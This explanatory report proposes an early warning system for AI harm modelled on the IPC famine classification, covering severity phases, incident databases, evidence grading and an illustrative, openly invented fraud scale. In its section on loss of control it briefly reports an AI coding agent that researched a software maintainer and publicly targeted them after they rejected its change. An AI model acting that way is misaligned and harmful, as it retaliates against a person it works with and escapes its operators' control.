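# An early warning system for AI harm, modelled on famine classification

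## What famine classification is, and how AI harm is monitored now

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is the common international scale for food crises. Experts from governments, United Nations agencies and aid organisations use it to place areas, and the people living in them, in one of five phases from adequate food to famine, both for the present and for a stated period ahead. Governments and donors use the results when they plan relief. The monitoring of AI harm is newer and less structured. Researchers and officials collect reports of cases in which an AI system hurt someone, or could have, and keep them in public databases. An early warning system for AI harm modelled on the IPC would have to use these reports, along with much other evidence, to grade how severe the harm is and project how it will change.

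### From a Somalia office to a world standard

Officials in India had codes for classifying famines in the 1880s, and by the early 2000s Oxfam, Médecins Sans Frontières, the World Food Programme and several others each had their own scheme. IPC Global Partners' *Integrated Food Security Phase Classification Technical Manual Version 1.1* (2008) reviews these schemes and criticises them mainly for being hard to compare. A Kenyan government project used the grades Normal, Alert, Alarm and Emergency, while Oxfam classified crises as Type 1, Type 2 or Type 3. Each grade was defined in words, which analysts in different places could read differently, so an "emergency" in one country might be milder than a situation that another team had graded lower.

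The classification of a crisis determined the form of the response, the source and amount of funding, the planning period and the division of work among agencies. IPC Global Partners also write that exaggerating a crisis wastes resources and can damage the livelihoods analysts mean to protect, while understating one can lead to deaths. Without shared criteria and standards of evidence, nobody could hold analysts accountable for either mistake.

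The Food Security Analysis Unit for Somalia, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization ran with European and American funding, developed the common scale, the IPC, and began using it in February 2004. Nicholas Haan, the unit's chief technical adviser, wrote the first manual, published in 2006. Somalia was a hard place to test the method because its people lived by crops, herds and fishing, and within a few years they faced drought, floods, fighting and a tsunami. The unit's analysts borrowed from earlier schemes and academic work, but they built the scale around judgements they already had to make in their daily work.

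Other agencies then adopted the IPC. Eight of them formed the first global partnership, which issued the 2008 manual. According to the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), Version 2.0 turned a local scheme into a global one in 2012. The 2021 manual lists 15 partner organisations. Four more, including the World Bank and the World Health Organization, joined in November 2023, bringing the total to 19, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute's announcement, *The IPC expands global partnership to further tackle food insecurity and malnutrition* (2023). The announcement also reports that more than 30 countries use the IPC and that it informs response decisions worth over 6 billion US dollars a year. Version 3.1 was still the current manual in November 2026.

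### The five phases

The manual contains three scales, for chronic food insecurity, acute malnutrition and acute food insecurity. The last is the one behind news reports of famine. It grades food deprivation that threatens lives or livelihoods at a given time, whatever the cause, the context or the duration. Its five phases, as FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* describes them, turn on what households can still manage:

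- **Phase 1, Minimal.** Households meet their essential needs, for food and other things, without unusual or unsustainable measures.
- **Phase 2, Stressed.** Households have just enough food but cannot afford some other essentials without straining their means.
- **Phase 3, Crisis.** Households have gaps in their diet that show up as raised acute malnutrition, or they avoid the gaps only by using up what they live from.
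- **Phase 4, Emergency.** The gaps are large, malnutrition is very high and people are dying in excess of the usual rate, or households hold this off only by emergency measures such as selling off their assets.
- **Phase 5, Famine.** Households face an extreme lack of food even after they have tried everything, and starvation, death and destitution are evident.

An area is classified in the most severe phase that at least 20 percent of its population is in or beyond. Phase 5, the most severe, is called "Catastrophe" for a household and "Famine" for an area, because classifying an area requires more evidence. An area is in Famine only if malnutrition and death rates have also passed fixed thresholds, so people can be in Phase 5 in a place that has no famine. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's science service, reported that about 1.4 million people were in Phase 5 in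 2025, across six countries and territories including Sudan, Gaza and Haiti.

### Four functions, and no data of its own

An IPC analysis has four functions, and analysts must complete the protocols for all four before the result counts as an IPC classification. The first is to build technical consensus. A working group in the country, which the government hosts where feasible, brings together specialists in nutrition, markets, agriculture and other fields from several organisations, and they must agree on the findings. The second is classification. The analysts compare the evidence with a reference table, judge how reliable each piece is, estimate how many people are in each phase and identify what is driving the situation. The third is to communicate the findings in a standard report and map, in time to be useful. The fourth is quality assurance, in which the group assesses its own work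 and, if necessary, asks for an outside review.

The IPC classification draws on information that others collect: food prices, rainfall records, post-harvest surveys, rapid field assessments, and nutrition and mortality figures. It adds to the information systems a country already has, and the IPC manual states explicitly that it is neither a tool for gathering information nor a method of measuring hunger directly. Analysts weigh the evidence together because no single source determines the phase, and persistent gaps in the evidence show where someone should fund a survey. The classification informs the choice of response but does not make it, and the IPC's partners warn against using it to judge whether an aid programme worked.

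In 2004, the Somalia unit introduced a systematic way to interpret evidence that mostly existed already. A body that did the same for AI harm would not need to run its own surveys or inspect every company, but it would need others to produce evidence worth interpreting.

FEWS NET, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network, is easy to confuse with the IPC because its maps use the same phases and colours. It is a single organisation that helped design the IPC and belongs to the partnership. Its analysts follow the main IPC protocols with one large exception: they can publish without the agreement of other agencies. FEWS NET therefore calls its work "IPC-compatible", and it lists timing, urgency and a need for independence as reasons an organisation might prefer to work alone. As a result, food security has one scale for both the classifications that many institutions negotiate and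 those that a single institution can produce quickly by itself. FEWS NET issues a map of current conditions and two projections that cover an eight-month outlook. On a companion set of maps, an exclamation mark shows areas that would probably be at least one phase worse without food aid.

### What counts as an AI incident

AI monitoring has gone some way towards a common vocabulary. In May 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published definitions that its expert group had worked out after a survey of more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws. An AI incident, according to Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, is an event, a circumstance or a run of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm, directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm qualify:

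- injury to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses count as hazards. The definitions also cover deliberate misuse and harm from two AI systems interacting. A company might cause an incident before it releases anything, for instance by infringing copyright when it trains a model.

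The OECD's terms are also roughly ordered by severity. A serious incident involves a death, grave harm to health, irreversible disruption of infrastructure or something comparable. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. Perset and Aranda took the definition of a disaster from the UN's disaster office and the Red Cross. Of the OECD's terms, it is the closest to the famine scale, because it refers to the state of a population and its ability to cope.

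The OECD's scale, however, has no numerical thresholds. The seriousness of an incident depends heavily on context, and each jurisdiction may judge it for itself. When the IPC's partners sorted the older famine schemes in 2008, they grouped together those that relied on verbal definitions. The OECD's terms would belong in that group and are open to the same objection, that two analysts can apply them in good faith and arrive at grades that cannot be compared.

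A second difference is that the IPC grades hunger whatever its cause, while an event counts as an AI incident only if an AI system led to the harm. Whoever records an incident must therefore first decide whether an AI system led to it. If a person who confided in a chatbot comes to harm, the harm may be clear while the chatbot's part in it remains in dispute for years.

### Where the databases find their cases

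Three public collections account for most of the AI harm monitoring relevant here, and all three depend mainly on what journalists and researchers have already made public.

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. The database's maintainers describe its contents as representative of "public incidents", meaning those that the popular or research press has covered, and not of everything that people in the industry know has happened. Its first set of incidents grew from lists of links that two researchers had put together. A research assistant searched Google for key words from those links, opened the promising results on the first three pages and added the relevant ones. Members of the public can now submit reports, which editors review.

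Recording an incident is quicker than describing it so that it can be compared with others. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, wrote a taxonomy of harm for the AI Incident Database. It separates tangible harms, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible ones, and harm that has occurred from harm that may follow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had been classified under this taxonomy. Its users regarded it more as an example of what annotation could do than as a finished system.

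The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a project of researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses a language model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm, but adds no new cases.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects cases automatically. OECD's *AI Incidents* gives 2023 as the start of the monitor's first phase, and the current procedure dates from November 2024. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into one "event". The monitor retrieves events tagged with terms such as "machine learning" or "facial recognition". A small language model filters out those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards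 or neither.

The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. An event first labelled an incident is relabelled a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the summary and record the type of harm, the severity, the country and the people affected. It also compares each new case with the ten most similar ones on file to avoid duplicates, but an article published more than four days after the event is still likely to enter the monitor as a separate case.

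The OECD gives two different figures for how many cases its monitor detects. One is around 10 incidents or hazards a day, out of about 1,000 AI events, and the other is an average of 30 a day. Over a year, that would be about 3,700 cases or about 11,000. The OECD does not verify the articles, and it acknowledges that the press probably covers only some of what happens. It is developing a way for people to submit cases directly, and it intends to add court rulings and the decisions of supervisory authorities.

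### Events and conditions

Two recent IPC analyses of Somalia provide something the databases do not, which is a forecast that is revised as new data arrive. The IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026), published in September, estimated that nearly 5.1 million people faced high levels of acute food insecurity between July and September, about 50% more than in the same months of 2025. It projected 5.4 million for October to December. It also found that nearly 26,000 displaced people around the town of Baidoa were likely to be in Catastrophe, and warned of a risk of famine there if flooding and displacement were worse than expected. The November update, also titled *SOMALIA* (2026), used new data on food, nutrition, deaths and displacement. It withdrew the famine risk for Baidoa because the severe floods had not occurred, kept the displaced people there in Phase 4 until the end of December, and lowered the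 national projection to 5.3 million.

A reader of those two notices learns how bad conditions are, who is affected, what the analysts expect by a certain date and what would change their minds. The AI collections contain reports of what has already happened, which their compilers can sort and follow over time. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, for example, groups the monitor's cases into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and separates the themes whose share of coverage is growing from those that come and go or decline. But these shares measure news coverage, so a rise in reports of AI-assisted fraud could mean more victims, more interested editors or simply more people using the tools. A bank or a ministry cannot tell which from the count alone, and the count contains no forecast.

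Nobody appears to have published a proposal to adapt the IPC to AI. Agreed definitions and proposals for better incident reporting exist, but any AI counterpart to the IPC's phases, technical working groups or famine projections is for now an illustration, with no institution to run it. It is unclear how much of the famine method would work for AI. Food analysts usually know roughly what a normal season looks like, whereas the normal level of an AI harm is often unknown. Crop failures also don't respond to being monitored, but some of the people who cause AI harm have reasons to hide it or to adapt once they know what the monitors are watching.

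## Severity phases and what an AI version would measure

The IPC's reference table has a column for each phase and a row for each kind of evidence that analysts may have about a population: what people eat, what they have given up in order to eat, how many children are malnourished and how many people are dying. The twenty percent rule then turns the analysts' estimates for households into a single phase for the area. Anyone designing an AI version would have to supply both the table and the rule. They would also have to decide whether to grade events or the state of a population. Nearly all existing AI scales grade events.

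### From households to phases

The most important rows cover food consumption and "livelihood change", meaning what households do to their income and possessions in order to eat. The IPC manual sets Phase 1 at an average of 2,350 kilocalories per person a day, enough for an active life, and Phase 2 at 2,100, enough for a sedentary one. A household below 2,100 has a food gap and is in Phase 3 or worse.

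These figures anchor the scale, but analysts instead use short questionnaires to estimate how many people eat too little. The Household Hunger Scale covers problems in getting food over the past 30 days. A score of 0 indicates Phase 1, and a score of 5 or 6 indicates Phase 5. Other questionnaires are less precise. One covers how often in the past week a household used five ways of coping with a food shortage, and a high score shows Phase 3 or worse but doesn't distinguish between those phases.

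Two families may eat the same meals while one pays for the food by selling its land. The family that sold its land belongs in a worse phase, because it has lost the means to feed itself next year. The manual's other examples of such emergency measures are eating the seed meant for the next planting and selling the last female animal. The indicator has a known bias because wealthier households have more animals to sell and easier access to loans, so they can appear worse off than families with nothing left to give up.

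A selection of the IPC's indicators shows how the columns differ:

| Phase | Household Hunger Scale | Most severe coping measures | Acutely malnourished children | Deaths per 10,000 people a day | Priority for response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | 0 | None | Under 5% | Under 0.5 | Build resilience, reduce disaster risk |
| 2 Stressed | 1 | Stress | 5–9.9% | Under 0.5 | Reduce disaster risk, protect livelihoods |
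| 3 Crisis | 2–3 | Crisis | 10–14.9% | 0.5–0.99 | Urgent: protect livelihoods, reduce food gaps |
| 4 Emergency | 4 | Emergency | 15–29.9% | 1–1.99 | Urgent: save lives and livelihoods |
| 5 Famine | 5–6 | Near exhaustion | 30% or more | 2 or more | Urgent: prevent or reverse widespread death and collapse |

Diets usually worsen first, then children lose weight, and then deaths rise, so an analyst who waited for the death rate could not give an early warning. Malnutrition and deaths also have causes other than hunger. The IPC therefore lets analysts use them to support or question a classification, but not to determine it. Analysts leave out deaths from injuries, and disregard a rise in malnutrition if an outbreak of disease explains it better than a lack of food does.

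Analysts also weigh local context when they choose a phase, rather than reading it straight off the table. In Tete, a province of Mozambique, a 2016 survey found that 44 percent of households had a "poor" score for the variety and frequency of what they ate. A poor score points to Phase 4 or 5. But the analysts knew that 13 percent of households scored poorly even after the harvest in a normal year, and that the usual local diet of cereals and vegetables lowers the score. Fewer than 10 percent were using emergency coping measures, and nothing else in the evidence pointed to Phase 4. The team therefore settled on Phase 3.

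### The twenty percent rule and the famine thresholds

To apply the twenty percent rule, analysts add up the share of people in each phase, starting with the most severe, until the total reaches at least 20 percent. Suppose 10 percent of an area's people are in Phase 5, 15 percent in Phase 4 and 30 percent in Phase 3. Phase 5 alone is below 20 percent, but adding Phase 4 brings the total to 25 percent, so the area is classified as Phase 4.

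The median household in this population is only in Phase 3. The rule sets the area's phase by its worst-off fifth, which suits a scale meant to direct relief, but a single phase leaves out a lot. If the area has 200,000 inhabitants, the map shows an Emergency even though 20,000 of them are in Catastrophe and 90,000 are not in crisis at all. The IPC therefore asks analysts to publish the number of people in each phase as well, where they can. The rule also makes a great deal depend on small differences around 20 percent, and published estimates tend to cluster just below that threshold.

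The rule is not enough for a famine. FEWS NET lists three thresholds that an area must reach:

- at least 20 percent of people have an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30 percent of children are acutely malnourished, judged by their weight for their height;
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day.

In a district of 100,000 people, that death rate means 20 deaths a day and 1,800 in three months. Analysts may still classify a famine if the evidence is clear for only two of the thresholds and suggests that the third has been met, but they publish it with a lower evidence grade.

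Analysts can assign a phase to a whole area or to a group of households that live in similar conditions, such as displaced people or the poorest farmers. An AI version would probably need group phases more than the famine system does, since people who share an AI risk often have an age or an occupation in common rather than a place.

### Why each phase has a priority for response

The manual sets an objective for each phase, and at Phase 3 "action" becomes "urgent action", so appeals and headlines report the number of people in Phase 3 or worse. The phase does not specify the type of aid, so someone must still work out whether an area in Phase 4 needs food, cash or new livestock.

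The phases roughly track what households still have to lose. A family in Phase 3 has assets that relief can protect, whereas a family in Phase 4 may not survive without help. Each boundary therefore falls roughly where a different kind of help becomes necessary, so a donor who knows the phase knows something about what to do. A scale of five equal calorie steps would be tidier but less useful to the donor. Designers of an AI scale could likewise start by asking what a bank, a regulator or a health service would do differently at each level, then look for indicators that separate the levels. Existing AI scales do not tie their levels to responses in this way.

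### How AI scales grade events

The OECD grades actual harm as an incident, a serious incident or a disaster. Perset and Aranda include a "series of events" in their definitions because several small incidents may together amount to a serious one. They do not specify how many incidents it takes, or over what period. An official with reports of 10,000 small frauds would have to decide without guidance whether to count them as one serious incident or 10,000 ordinary ones.

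The harm framework from CSET, the Georgetown think tank, tests whether something counts as AI harm at all, and has no severity grades. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires a person, place or thing that suffered harm or could have, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. A driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 fails the test because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. The self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 passes because its AI had trouble recognising jaywalkers as pedestrians.

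Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread to later versions. Their experience suggests that grading would be difficult, because annotators agreed most on deaths and least on intangible harm. One case that divided opinion was a Scottish football club's automatic camera, which kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that a disappointment and others emotional distress. An earlier CSET taxonomy did grade severity, but the AI Incident Database defines its "Critical" grade to cover both cases in which many people were killed and cases in which many almost were, so a reader could not tell from the grade whether anyone had died.

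The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has the most detailed scale. A language model rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. The initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker holds about 1,600 incidents. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, published thresholds for ten types of harm, with the same five level names, for a survey in which experts forecast the damage from 24 AI risks. For physical harm, Level 2 means injuries without deaths, Level 3 means 1 to 99 deaths, and Level 4 extends to a million deaths.

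Financial loss reaches Level 3 at $1 million and Level 4 at $100 million. Level 4 ends at $10 billion and Level 5 begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. That gap would be easy to fix, but the ratings are also ordinal, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats them that way. This is a more lasting limit. Level 4 is worse than Level 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so adding up the ratings of a thousand incidents would not measure how much harm a country has suffered.

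Nuclear safety has an older scale of the same kind, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 so that governments could tell the public consistently how serious an event was. It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) places the Chernobyl accident at Level 7, Three Mile Island at Level 5, and an event that causes a single death from radiation at Level 4.

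Raters judge each event by its effect on people and the environment, the state of the barriers that contain radiation, and "defence in depth", the layers of protection that should stop a fault from becoming an accident. The highest of the three results becomes the event's rating. An event that hurt nobody can therefore still get a rating because a safeguard did not work as intended.

INES does not cover malicious acts, which account for a large part of AI harm, including fraud. IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* also warns against using the ratings to compare the safety of facilities or countries, or to trigger an emergency response. Comparing places and prompting a response are the IPC's two main purposes.

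### Events and populations

A scale for events depends on where one event stops and the next begins. When the Fukushima nuclear plant failed in 2011, officials first rated it Level 5. They raised the rating to Level 7 once they treated three reactors as a single event and combined their releases of radioactive material. People who compile AI incidents face the same choice thousands of times. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools three incident collections, counts one harmful event or one continuous episode as one incident, including any later lawsuits and fines. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicates, but it counts a scam that runs for an afternoon the same as a chatbot fault that affects users for a year.

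Some harms can't be counted as separate episodes. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes "standing conditions", harms that continue at low severity across a large population without a clear start or end. Its examples include psychological harm from conversations with AI, cumulative manipulation and the slow erosion of reliable information. Such harms can occur even if no single conversation is serious enough to report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges the same gap in its own scale, which misses diffuse harms such as the displacement of workers because it rates individual incidents.

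The IPC handles this sort of harm easily. Hunger rarely begins on a particular day, but analysts assess the state a district's people are in, so they don't have to decide how many hunger events it has had. However, the IPC can register only changes to people's lives that have already happened or that analysts expect. If a port that supplies a whole country nearly burns down, households eat as before and the current phase doesn't change. INES raters, by contrast, could rate a near miss at a reactor the same day. Grading populations also reveals little about a severe harm to very few people, and it requires surveys or similar evidence from people to whom nothing unusual happened, whereas an event can be rated from a good account of the event alone.

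*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) does look at populations. It estimates whether a harm is becoming more frequent per opportunity for it to occur, and whether those opportunities are increasing, then labels the harm Escalating, Mitigating, Concentrating or Receding. These labels show the direction of change but not the level of harm. Equivalent labels for famine would show that hunger was getting worse, but not whether the area was in Phase 2 or Phase 4. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a Receding harm may still be a heavy burden, and that a Concentrating harm at a high level may be more urgent than an Escalating one at a low level.

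### An illustrative scale for fraud

AI-assisted fraud is a reasonable harm for testing a phase table because its main effect is a loss of money, which people can report and banks can often confirm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of recorded incidents in each year from 2021 to 2025. Even if this trend exists only in the reports, it is a fair reason to want a better measure.

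Mengesha and colleagues recommend defining the question before looking for data, by specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. Here the question might be how many adults with a phone or a bank account in one country suffered an unrecovered loss from AI-assisted fraud in the past year, and how badly the loss affected them. The following table is an illustration. No institution has proposed it, and all its numbers are invented.

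| Phase | Situation of an adult | Unrecovered loss in the past year, as a share of yearly income (invented) | Evictions and insolvencies after fraud, per 100,000 adults a year (invented) | Priority for response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Uses phone and bank normally, and recovers any losses | None | Under 1 | Keep records, teach people to recognise fraud |
| 2 Stressed | Absorbs a small loss, or gives up useful services for fear of fraud | Under 2% | 1–9 | Warn the public, tighten checks on new payees |
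| 3 Crisis | Borrows or cuts essential spending to cover a loss | 2% to under 10% | 10–49 | Urgent: delay suspicious payments, speed up refunds |
| 4 Emergency | Loses most savings and falls behind with rent or bills | 10% to 50% | 50–499 | Urgent: pay hardship grants, close the channels in use |
| 5 Catastrophe | Loses a home or livelihood and has no means of recovery | Over 50% | 500 or more | Urgent: restrict remote payments, prevent general destitution |

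The columns follow the IPC's logic. The loss corresponds to the food gap, and borrowing or giving up services corresponds to the coping measures. Evictions and insolvencies take the place of deaths. They are serious and come late, and courts record them whether or not anyone is studying fraud. They also have many other causes, so analysts should use them to support a classification but not to decide it.

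The IPC's twenty percent rule, however, does not work for AI harm. A fifth of the population is a workable threshold for hunger because drought and war affect most people in a district to some degree, but fraud ruins a few people without affecting their neighbours. Suppose a country has 40 million adults, with 0.02 percent in Phase 5, 0.48 percent in Phase 4, 1.5 percent in Phase 3 and 6 percent in Phase 2. Only 8 percent are in Phase 2 or worse, so the rule would put the country in Phase 1, Minimal, even though 200,000 adults have lost at least a tenth of a year's income and 8,000 of them have lost a home or a livelihood.

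If the threshold were 1 percent, the country would be in Phase 3, because 2 percent of adults are in Phase 3 or worse and only 0.5 percent are in Phase 4 or worse. But the only reason for choosing 1 percent is that it gives a plausible answer here. Somebody would have to justify the threshold, ideally by finding the level at which banks and welfare offices can no longer help every victim through their ordinary procedures.

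Classifying groups would also help. If 4 million of the adults are over 75, and 60,000 of them have fallen into Phase 4 or worse, that is 1.5 percent of the group, which puts it in Phase 4 while the country as a whole is in Phase 3. A bank could then delay large transfers from older customers' accounts without slowing everyone's payments.

The table refers to *unrecovered* losses because the IPC's current phases describe people's actual conditions, including the effect of aid. A country might be in Phase 2 only because its banks refund most victims. The phase label would then need a marker like FEWS NET's exclamation mark to show that conditions would be worse without the refunds. Otherwise a government might conclude from the low phase that the refunds were no longer necessary.

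The weakest part of the table is the term "AI-assisted". A man who sends money to someone with his daughter's voice may never learn whether it was a recording, an impersonator or a clone. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in deepfake scams, and they had only a weak measure of how many people were exposed to voice-clone fraud. An AI version could follow the IPC more closely by grading fraud of every kind, then naming AI as a driver where the evidence supports it, as food analysts name drought or conflict. The phase would then not depend on victims knowing whether AI was used.

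This is a drawback for anyone who wants to regulate AI. If criminals replaced ordinary scams with AI-assisted ones and total losses stayed the same, the phase would not change. That would be accurate for most victims, who would be no worse off. But a regulator would have to find the shift in the list of drivers, so the quality of that list matters more than it does on a famine map.

### One scale or several

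A single scale for every AI harm would let a government compare fraud with psychological harm and decide where to spend its money first. Under the MIT FutureTech thresholds, for example, Level 4 covers up to a million deaths, financial losses from $100 million, and privacy breaches that affect more than a million people. A leak of two million customer records would therefore have the same rating as a disaster that killed half a million people. That equivalence is probably an unintended result of using the same five levels for ten different harms.

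Gomez and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own framework. Putting loss of life, distress, violations of dignity and political manipulation on one numerical scale treats them as comparable, and the researchers do not claim that the comparison is free of value judgements. They add that harms that are easy to count, such as casualties and property damage, fit a scale of thresholds more readily than diffuse harms, and so get more institutional attention.

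In the famine system, the death rate gives the severe phases a common reference point. Hunger can end in death whether a flood or a siege caused it, and deaths can be compared across countries. AI harms have no such shared endpoint. Most fraud kills nobody, and money, a natural measure of fraud, would be a poor measure of despair.

The best general basis for severity phases may be people's capacity to cope, which the OECD's definition of a disaster mentions and which underlies the IPC's household phases. The concept fits both fraud and psychological harm. A person harmed by long conversations with a chatbot might lose sleep, then stop seeing friends, then become unable to work, and finally need hospital care, losing at each step something they relied on to recover.

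The thresholds for psychological harm would have almost nothing in common with those for fraud. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, exhibited risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues use this figure as an example of a standing condition, though it does not show that the chatbot caused any of the distress. Even half a million people would not reach the invented threshold of 1 percent, let alone 20 percent. Existing event scales also underrate this kind of harm. When Gomez and colleagues tried to rate severe psychological harm, it scored below the "severe" level in every category. A psychological scale would need its own table, with thresholds from clinicians and its own rule about how many people must be affected.

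Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, does not fit the design. A death rate, or any other measure of the population's condition, would stay at zero until the event that people fear had happened. Gomez and colleagues examined a case in which an AI coding agent researched a software maintainer and publicly targeted them after they rejected its proposed change. The direct harm fell on one person. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it, so it was unclear who could have stopped it.

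For such cases, INES is a better model than the IPC. A rater could consider how bad the event might have become and how many safeguards were still working, and give it a high level even if almost nobody was hurt. This event scale would be used alongside the phase tables but kept separate from them. Unlike INES, it would have to cover deliberate misuse.

The IPC offers a precedent for separate scales, since it keeps its three apart because each informs a different kind of action. The acute scale is for measures that bring results within a year, and the chronic scale is for longer programmes. Malnutrition has its own phases, from Acceptable to Extremely Critical, because disease can cause it even where there is enough food. The scales use harmonised procedures, so an analyst who knows one can quickly learn another. A fraud scale would resemble the acute one, because losses can rise within weeks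 and banks can respond within days. A scale for persistent psychological harm seems closer to the chronic one.

Separate scales would make it harder to say which harm is worst, and a body that published a dozen of them might be ignored. Some comparison would still be possible if each phase meant the same level of urgency on every scale. Phase 3, for example, would always mean that ordinary services were no longer enough and someone had to act soon. A health ministry and a financial regulator could then compare their positions without agreeing on how many lost savings accounts equal one hospital admission. They would still disagree about what counts as "soon" for each harm, but officials can draw on their own duties and resources to decide that, and they have less to go on when weighing distress against financial loss.

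## Evidence, rates and missing baselines

Analysts need evidence to place people in a phase table, and most evidence about a crisis is late, partial or gathered for another purpose. Food analysts follow written rules for weighing each piece of evidence, and they can compare it with population figures and records from normal years. People who monitor AI harm seldom know even how many people used the system involved.

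### How the IPC grades evidence

Under the IPC manual, every piece of evidence gets a reliability score, whether it is a satellite estimate of rainfall, a household survey or notes from a group discussion. The score combines soundness of method with time relevance, or how well the evidence reflects conditions in the period under analysis. Evidence that is good on both counts scores R2, "reliable". One limitation lowers the score to R1+, and two lower it to R1−. Analysts may use weaker material, R0, as background, but it normally doesn't count towards the minimum evidence they need.

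In the manual's examples, rainfall estimates compared with a 30-year average score R2, as does a recent hunger survey that covers more than 25 randomly chosen clusters of households. An aid worker's report based on a two-day trip and informal conversations scores R1+. A report from travellers who noticed dry fields on holiday two months ago scores below R1. A telephone survey has a good method only if it reaches at least 150 households in a place where more than 75 percent own a working phone.

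The scores then determine the evidence level, which the IPC publishes as one to three stars. Direct evidence means evidence on the reference table's indicators of food consumption or livelihood change.

| Evidence level | Minimum direct evidence | Minimum other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| * Acceptable | One piece at R1+ | Four pieces at R1 |
| ** Medium | One piece at R2, or two at R1 | Five pieces at R1 |
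| *** High | Two pieces at R2 | Six pieces at R1 |

At least two of the other pieces of evidence must come from the season of analysis. If an area's evidence earns one star, analysts may publish a phase for the area but not the number of people in each phase. An area with evidence below one star appears in grey on the map, without a phase, though special rules apply where fighting or officials keep surveyors out.

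An AI body could adopt this scoring almost unchanged. A random survey of adults about this year's fraud losses would score R2, and last year's survey would score R1+. A news report about one victim, however accurate, would probably score R0 as evidence about a population, because one case can't show how common the harm is. By that standard, the incident databases on their own would rarely receive even one star.

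### What ninety households can show

The manual gives a formula for the number of households a survey needs:

n ≥ d × Z² × P × (1 − P) / D²

P is the share of households that analysts expect to find in a given condition. The manual uses 20 percent, because that share decides an area's phase. D is the margin of error, 8.5 percentage points. Z sets the confidence level, and 1.65 corresponds to 90 percent. The design effect, d, accounts for neighbours' tendency to resemble one another, which means 90 interviews in a few villages provide less information than 90 spread at random. The manual sets d at 1.5.

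The calculation is 1.5 × 2.7225 × 0.16 / 0.007225, or about 90. The IPC therefore accepts 90 households in at least five clusters as the smallest usable survey, though only as a "limited" method. If such a survey finds 20 percent of households in Phase 4 or worse, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 11.5 to 28.5 percent. The survey alone can't show whether an area meets the 20 percent threshold, which is one reason the IPC requires several pieces of evidence.

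AI harms are often much rarer. If fraud were at the invented 1 percent threshold, a sample of 90 adults would contain about one victim. A survey would need nearly 6,500 adults to measure a 1 percent share to within a quarter of a percentage point, with the same confidence and design effect. A national statistics office could run a survey that size, but repeating it for every age group and type of harm would be expensive.

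A larger obstacle is the lack of a sampling frame, the list from which surveyors draw their sample. Food surveyors can start from a census or a list of settlements, and a fraud survey of all adults could do the same. Nobody outside the companies and agencies involved has a list of chatbot conversations, automated credit decisions or police face searches. Incident databases can't replace such a list, because adding more publicised cases doesn't make a database representative.

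### What a normal year looks like

Food analysts also have baselines. They can compare this year's rain with the 30-year average, and they know when the harvest comes in and when stocks run low, so they don't mistake the usual lean months for a new crisis. Their rough upper limit for a normal death rate is 0.5 per 10,000 people a day, the ceiling of the IPC's two mildest phases. They also note whether an area has been in Phase 3 or worse in at least three of the past ten years.

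The most detailed baselines describe how households ordinarily live. In the Household Economy Approach, trained analysts hold about 50 interviews with groups and well-informed local people to learn where households get their food and income. They can then estimate how much of that food and income households would lose after a failed harvest or a price rise. A quicker version needs about 30 interviews. The IPC counts a baseline as current for up to ten years if livelihoods have not changed much, and for up to five years in unstable places.

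An AI baseline would go out of date much sooner. ChatGPT grew from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. OpenAI also changed the model behind it during that time. Even a careful study of chatbot use in early 2024 would have described a much smaller group using different software.

### Three causes of a rising count

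Mengesha and colleagues break a count of AI incidents down into three factors. In simplified form, they multiply together, with exposure as the number of opportunities for harm:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share recorded

Suppose that use of a system triples and better safeguards halve the harm per use. The number of people harmed then rises by half. If press interest also doubles the share of cases that reach a database, the recorded count triples. If that share instead falls by two-thirds, the count halves.

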